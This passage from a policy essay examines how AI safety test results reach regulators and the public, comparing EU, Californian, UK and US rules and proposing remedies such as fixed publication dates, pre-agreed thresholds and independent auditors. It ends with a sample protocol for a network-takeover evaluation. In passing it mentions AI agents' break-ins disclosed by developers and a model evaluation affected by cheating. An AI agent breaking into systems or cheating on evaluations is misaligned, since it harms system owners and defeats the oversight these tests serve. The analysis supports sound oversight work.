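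California's law is better than Europe's in one respect, because it requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessment by the time they release a model. Under the EU code, the full report goes to the AI Office. Journalists and rival developers may therefore be better placed to spot a weak test in California than in the EU, although only EU regulators could do much about it.

The version of SB 813 that California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have rewarded developers for good test results. Private bodies approved by the state would certify models that passed their tests, and the developer of a certified model would have a defence if someone sued it for injury or damage. This would give developers a reason to volunteer for testing, which a threat of fines does not. But they would also have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers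 would have a reason to be lenient.

State AI laws face political pressure too. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order intended to limit them. According to the *Winter AI Wrap*, the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and linked some federal funding to states' compliance with national policy. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the prospect of a federal lawsuit may make a state attorney general hesitate to bring the first case.

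### Reading a law that nobody has tested

These laws have no record of enforcement, but their wording shows who would learn of a bad result and what they could do about it. On that basis, the EU's law is clearly the strongest. If the AI Office itself had made AISI's early progress against Fable 5's safeguards, say in 2027, the Commission could have demanded more access, ordered a fix and blocked the release if the developer had broken the Act.

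Some evidence also suggests that the EU's duties already lead companies to give regulators information. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their agents' break-ins before they told the public, and OpenAI filed a formal report on one break-in. They might have done so without a law, since both also disclosed the incidents voluntarily. The replies of 24 November are better evidence, because the companies' voluntary documents had not satisfied the AI Office.

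No provision states the level of risk at which the Commission would act, and officials may not know it themselves until a case forces them to choose. An absence of fines will therefore be hard to interpret. Developers might be complying because they fear the penalty, or they might have noticed that the Commission is reluctant to impose it. Incidents that outsiders discover may help show which is true. If researchers keep finding cases like RubyGems that the AI Office never received a report on, fear of the penalty can't be having much effect.

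## Institutional remedies and the evidence for them

The European Commission may act on a bad test result but does not have to, and this discretion is only one of the places where a finding can lose its effect. Reformers have proposed remedies for most of the six steps, but a remedy for one step can fail because of another. For example, a minister who must answer every report can stop asking for reports. Several of these remedies have a track record in fields such as air accident investigation, clinical trials and public budgeting, but not in decisions about AI models.

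### Publication by a fixed date

The UK's 12-week rule for publishing government research sets the time limit before anyone knows the result, which should stop departments from waiting for a convenient week. Sedley could not work out how often departments published on time because their records were too poor. A similar American rule for clinical trials is easier to check because researchers have to register a trial near its start, so outsiders can see which results are missing.

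Under a US law of 2007, the sponsors of many drug and device trials must report results within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due, and reported in 2020 that sponsors had submitted results on time for 41% and, including late submissions, for 64%. The regulator could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone. Because the deadline was not enforced, more than a third of the results were still missing, although critics could use the register to identify exactly which sponsors had broken the rule.

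Britain's Office for National Statistics announces in advance when it will release figures such as unemployment, so ministers can't hold back a bad figure until after an election. In 2017 it also stopped showing the figures to ministers and officials a day early.

A fixed publication date can lead a department to release work that isn't ready. The Troubled Families evaluation had real data problems, and publishing a wrong result would have helped nobody. But the department could have published a short note on the due date saying what the evaluators had found so far, what was in doubt and who was checking it.

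Results with security implications need a different arrangement, usually a public summary with a classified annex. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the US government has published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies know when the rules apply, but has kept its assessment methods classified. She wants the same for AI models. A developer might then train a model to score just under a published threshold, but keeping the test tasks secret would make this difficult.

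Someone still has to approve what the public may see. The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee needs the prime minister's clearance before it publishes. It sent him a report on Russian interference on 17 October 2019, eight weeks before a general election, and published it only in July 2020. Part of the delay came from appointing a new committee after the election, but no binding deadline required the prime minister to clear the report before the election. A better rule would set the summary's contents and publication date in advance. The minister could remove an item only by signing a public notice of the removal.

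British practice on AI still depends on goodwill. The letter from AISI's directors became public because Burnham asked for it to be published, and a prime minister who disliked it could have kept it private.

### A duty to respond

A government can publish a finding and then ignore it. A duty to respond requires it to answer the finding publicly by a set date.

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to respond to the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that advises on cutting emissions. The committee reports to Parliament on progress each summer, and ministers must reply by 15 October. Ministers must also set a legal cap on emissions, called a carbon budget, about 12 years before each five-year period begins. If the cap differs from the committee's recommendation, they must publish their reasons.

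UK ministers accepted the level the Climate Change Committee recommended for the fourth, fifth and sixth carbon budgets, which cover 2023 to 2037. They have done much worse at delivering the policies needed to meet those budgets. In 2019 the committee found that the government had fully delivered only one of 25 policies it had called critical a year earlier. A minister loses very little by setting a distant cap, while insulating homes costs money now. A duty to respond requires ministers to answer the committee, but it doesn't change their incentive to act.

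Courts can enforce a duty to explain. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the UK government's net zero strategy breached the Climate Change Act 2008. Officials had quantified only about 95% of the cuts required under the sixth carbon budget, and they had not told the minister who approved the strategy about the gap. The report to Parliament also omitted required figures. The judge ordered a fuller report but did not choose the policies.

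In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't make rules. The transportation secretary has 90 days to reply in writing to each recommendation the board sends them, saying whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it and giving reasons for any refusal. The board has issued more than 14,000 recommendations since 1967 and says that recipients have adopted over 80% of them.

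That is a high rate, but the board itself judges what counts as adoption, and it counts a changed checklist the same as a new braking system. Many recipients are companies or states with no legal duty to reply, so we can't tell from the figure how much such a duty increases adoption. Meg Russell and Meghan Benton found that, from 1997 to 2010, ministers accepted around 40% of the recommendations of seven House of Commons committees, at least in part, and carried out a similar share. This lower rate may have more to do with what the board and the committees ask for than with how ministers have to answer them.

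Adoption can also take decades. After a head-on train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began to press for automatic systems that stop a train before it crashes. Congress required them in 2008, weeks after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. The California disaster created the political demand that the recommendation had lacked, much as Kingdon's theory predicts.

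A department can meet a duty to respond without saying anything of substance. UK ministers normally have two months to answer a parliamentary committee, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) states, but they can word the answer as they like. The rule for NTSB recommendations is better because it makes the US transportation secretary choose between adopting and refusing them. Federal law also protects step 1 by requiring the board to investigate civil aviation accidents whether or not the secretary wants to know the cause.

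### Thresholds agreed before the result

Medical trials provide good evidence of what happens when people choose their standard of success after seeing the data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. From about 2000, researchers had to register that outcome in advance, and only 2 of the next 25 trials found one. Registration may not explain the whole fall, because ordinary treatment had also improved, leaving less for new treatments to add. But given the size of the fall, freedom to choose the outcome afterwards probably accounted for some of the earlier successes.

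A threshold can go out of date quickly. In August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not consider raising interest rates until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%, which it expected to take about three years. Unemployment was close to 7% within six months, although the economy was still weak, and the Bank replaced the threshold in February 2014. AI tests can go out of date just as fast, as AISI found when models beat a simulation it had expected to last for months.

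The Bank had prepared for this by calling 7% unemployment a threshold for reconsidering its policy, not a trigger for raising interest rates. It could keep rates low after unemployment fell to that level, but it had to explain why. A threshold for AI models could work the same way. Ministers could also change the threshold, as they did with NICE's, provided the change was made openly, applied to every model and came between decisions.

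### Independence and the fiscal councils

Finance ministers have a reason to forecast fast growth, because such forecasts let them promise tax cuts and new spending without appearing to borrow more. In a 2011 study of 33 countries, the economist Jeffrey Frankel found that official forecasts of the budget balance were too favourable by an average of 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Chile avoided this bias. Its government had left the most important estimates, the long-run copper price and the economy's trend output, to panels of independent experts.

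Many countries have set up independent fiscal councils, which make or check the government's forecasts. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues reported in 2019 that countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and kept to their fiscal rules more often. This is the best statistical evidence that an independent evaluator can reduce political bias, but it doesn't prove that the councils made the forecasts more honest, because a government that already wants honest forecasts is more likely to create a council and leave it alone. In Hungary, the new council criticised the government's budget plans in 2010, and the government took away its funding and staff within months.

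Independent evaluators still make mistakes. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, created in 2010, has repeatedly expected productivity to grow faster than it did. Ministers can also avoid independent evaluation by not requesting it. In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the office, and government bond prices fell sharply. A 2024 act now requires the office to assess any very large tax or spending measure, even if the Treasury doesn't request an assessment.

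Legal protection from dismissal has become less reliable in the United States. President Trump removed a member of the NTSB in May 2025, before his term ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and that partisan influence on them is likely to grow. An American AI evaluator would therefore need other protections, such as its own income, a right to publish or, like GAO, a place in the legislative branch.

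### Tests timed for decisions already on the calendar

The US city trials suggest that officials use a finding more readily when it improves something they already do. Washington State used findings in this way when setting its budget. In 2005 its legislature faced a forecast that the state would need new prisons, and asked its research institute which programmes could reduce crime at a lower cost. The institute reported in October 2006, in time for the next two-year budget. The legislature put about $48 million into programmes with good evidence, and the state dropped one of the planned prisons. This is a single, well-known success, but the timing clearly helped, because legislators had to decide about prisons anyway.

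Tying research to the budget calendar can exclude questions that take a long time to answer, as OMB's 12-month limit may do. Evaluators can partly avoid this by running a long study and giving officials interim results for each budget.

Companies decide when to release AI models, so governments control fewer of the dates, but governments do control their own purchases. A department that buys an AI system for its staff already completes a file that an official signs, and a test result could become a standard part of that file. This would not stop a public release, but it would put findings in front of officials who had to make a decision.

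### The American AI Security Act

US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before their release, and information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for this review, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that it could extend this only once, by another 30 days.

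The bill would require pre-deployment access and give a bad result legal force, because a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. The June executive order created a voluntary system that does neither. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, which is probably true of weapons-related testing.

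The main weakness is that the developer may release the model if the government doesn't finish its review by the deadline. This protects companies from an agency that delays forever, but it also gives the minister in the worked example a new way to ignore a test. She could leave the evaluator short of staff, let the deadline pass and never have a finding to explain. If an unfinished review blocked the release instead, a government could ban a model by neglect. A compromise would be to hold the model for a short extra period and require the responsible official to tell Congress publicly why the review was late.

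Publication would remain a problem if the NSA's conclusions stayed inside government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the June order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, since nobody outside can catch an error. The bill partly separates these jobs by having the Commerce Department write the regulations. The Federation would instead use research centres that the government funds but outside organisations run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres take no money from AI developers but depend on the defence department, which includes the NSA, so they could resist pressure from a company more easily than pressure from the department.

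A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Commerce would have a power designed for suspending models, instead of the export controls it used against Fable 5. But the quoted phrase specifies no test or score, so the secretary would still choose the threshold after seeing the evaluation result.

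Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass many bills with some Republican help, but well short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

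### A clearinghouse for auditors

AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators. To address this, the Federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from the AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually direct evidence for this design. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial of 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements.

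Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. In the reformed group, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each mattered. Measuring smoke is also far easier than testing an AI model, where a second team could honestly reach a different answer. Even so, the trial shows that who hires the auditor can change what the auditor reports.

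The American clearinghouse would be voluntary, unlike the reformed system in Gujarat, which factories had to join. Developers with the most to hide could therefore stay out. Customers and insurers might come to treat a developer's absence as a warning, but only if most companies had joined. The clearinghouse would also not change step 5, because no official would have to act on a failed audit.

### Statutory status for CAISI and AISI

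CAISI exists because commerce secretaries have chosen to keep it. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish it in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year, compared with up to $10 million appropriated for 2026. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money each year.

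A broader draft, which Obernolte leads with the Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further on funding. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it would provide $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and a power to charge fees to large developers and licensed auditors. The fees could help CAISI keep operating if its budget were cut. But the commerce secretary would still appoint its director, and the summary mentions no fixed term. The law would make CAISI harder to abolish but would do little to prevent officials from ordering it to stop publishing. Requiring CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation would do more to address the halt of June 2026 than the extra money would.

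The draft would require large developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, and each developer would choose its own. Letting developers choose and hire their auditors repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, although CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence. The draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by a model they had audited, which gives them one less reason to be careful.

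In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI's assessment differs from the company's. The committee wants a separate regulator that could also pause risky training, while AISI would keep to testing, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The NTSB similarly investigates without the power to punish. It needs people to tell it what went wrong, and they may speak more freely as a result.

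A legal right of access might lose AISI some goodwill. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) already describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. The right could also conflict with American rules. The US framework is secret, and one of the unknowns listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British law could entitle AISI to a model that American rules forbid the developer to share, and the two governments would have to settle the conflict.

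### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that leading developers give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic offered them desks, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. Evaluators who work in the building could notice a shortcut in testing months before release, while it is still easy to fix. They could also see models that a company uses only internally.

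*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a compulsory version, with independent examiners inside AI companies and a published scale of hazards. The idea comes from federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. In those fields, examiners can come to see things as the company does, so the US nuclear regulator normally moves its resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years.

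Bank ratings depend partly on who employs the examiner. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks under the same rules. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State regulators answer to governments that may worry more about local jobs and lending. An embedded AI evaluator whom the company can remove has a stronger reason to be lenient than either kind of supervisor.

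The voluntary pledges therefore depend on their terms, which outsiders would need to see. The most important are whether evaluators can publish without permission and whether they must tell the government about a serious danger. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would require developers to give qualified testers the access they need and would have government and independent experts test models continuously. This would make it harder for a company to end access after a bad report.

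| Proposal | Steps it would repair | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | 2 (access) and 5 (a result can hold up release) | 4; a missed deadline lets the model out |
| Auditor clearinghouse | 2 (who chooses and pays the tester) | 5; companies may stay out |
| CAISI in law | 1 and 2 (a permanent body with more money) | 3 and 4, while the commerce secretary controls the director |
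| AISI with a separate regulator | 2 (access) and 5 (power to stop a release) | 4, unless the law also requires publication |
| Embedded evaluators | 2, and 6 if they stay after release | 3 to 5, unless they may report and publish freely |

None of these proposals would be enough alone. Most of the gaps are at steps 3 and 4, which are also the cheapest to fix. An evaluator needs money and expert staff to test a model, but a rule on who receives the report and when the public sees it costs almost nothing.

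### A one-page protocol

The protocol below combines several of these remedies for a single cyber evaluation. It is designed for a country where the law lets a minister delay a release, which is not the case in Britain. The government and the evaluator would agree on the protocol before any developer submitted a model.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a skilled user get this model to take over a defended company network? |
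| Test | 40 separate attempts on a secret simulated network, using the release version with its safeguards on |
| Counting rule | A takeover by any method counts; the evaluator repeats runs that crash |
| Threshold | 5 or more takeovers |
| Report | Day 20, in the same words to the minister and a parliamentary committee |
| Who decides | The technology minister, who signs the decision |
| Deadline | Day 30 |
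| If she makes no decision | The developer waits 30 more days and may then release the model; the minister explains the delay to Parliament |
| Public summary | Day 30: version, access, result, uncertainty, threshold and decision, with the methods in a secret annex |
| Retest | One, on new tasks, after the developer has made a fix |
| Review | Day 120, by the national auditor |

The counting rule exists because METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The threshold can produce both false alarms and misses. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5% of the time in the long run has about a 5% chance of reaching five takeovers and causing a false alarm. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 8% chance of staying below five and being missed. Lowering the threshold to four would cut the miss rate to 3% but raise the false alarm rate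 to 14%. The minister chooses the threshold, using error rates that the evaluator can calculate.

Suppose a developer submits a model called Heron, and a general election falls on day 60. Heron takes over the network in 7 of the 40 attempts, or 17.5%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 33%. The evaluator reports on day 20 that Heron has crossed the threshold. The minister can't wait until after the election to publish the result, and she can't raise the threshold to eight takeovers for Heron.

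She could hold the release while the developer improves the safeguards. If the retest produced two takeovers, the developer could release the model. The protocol allows only one retest because a model can pass by luck. A model with a true success rate of 20% would have about a one in three chance of passing at least once in five tries.

She could also overrule the finding. On day 30 she might publish a statement accepting the result but confirming that Heron will go on sale anyway. She might reason that hospitals need the model to find flaws in their own systems, and that a delay would give little protection because she expects a foreign developer to offer an equally capable model for download within six weeks. She might limit the first month's sales to businesses whose identity the developer had checked.

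This would be lawful because the protocol leaves the decision to her and requires only that she make it on time, state the finding correctly and give her reasons. A court could ask whether she had done these things and whether her reasons were rational, but not whether it would have made the same choice. Voters would have 30 days to consider the risk she had accepted. On day 120 the auditor would check whether the foreign model had appeared and whether the hospitals had used Heron as she predicted.
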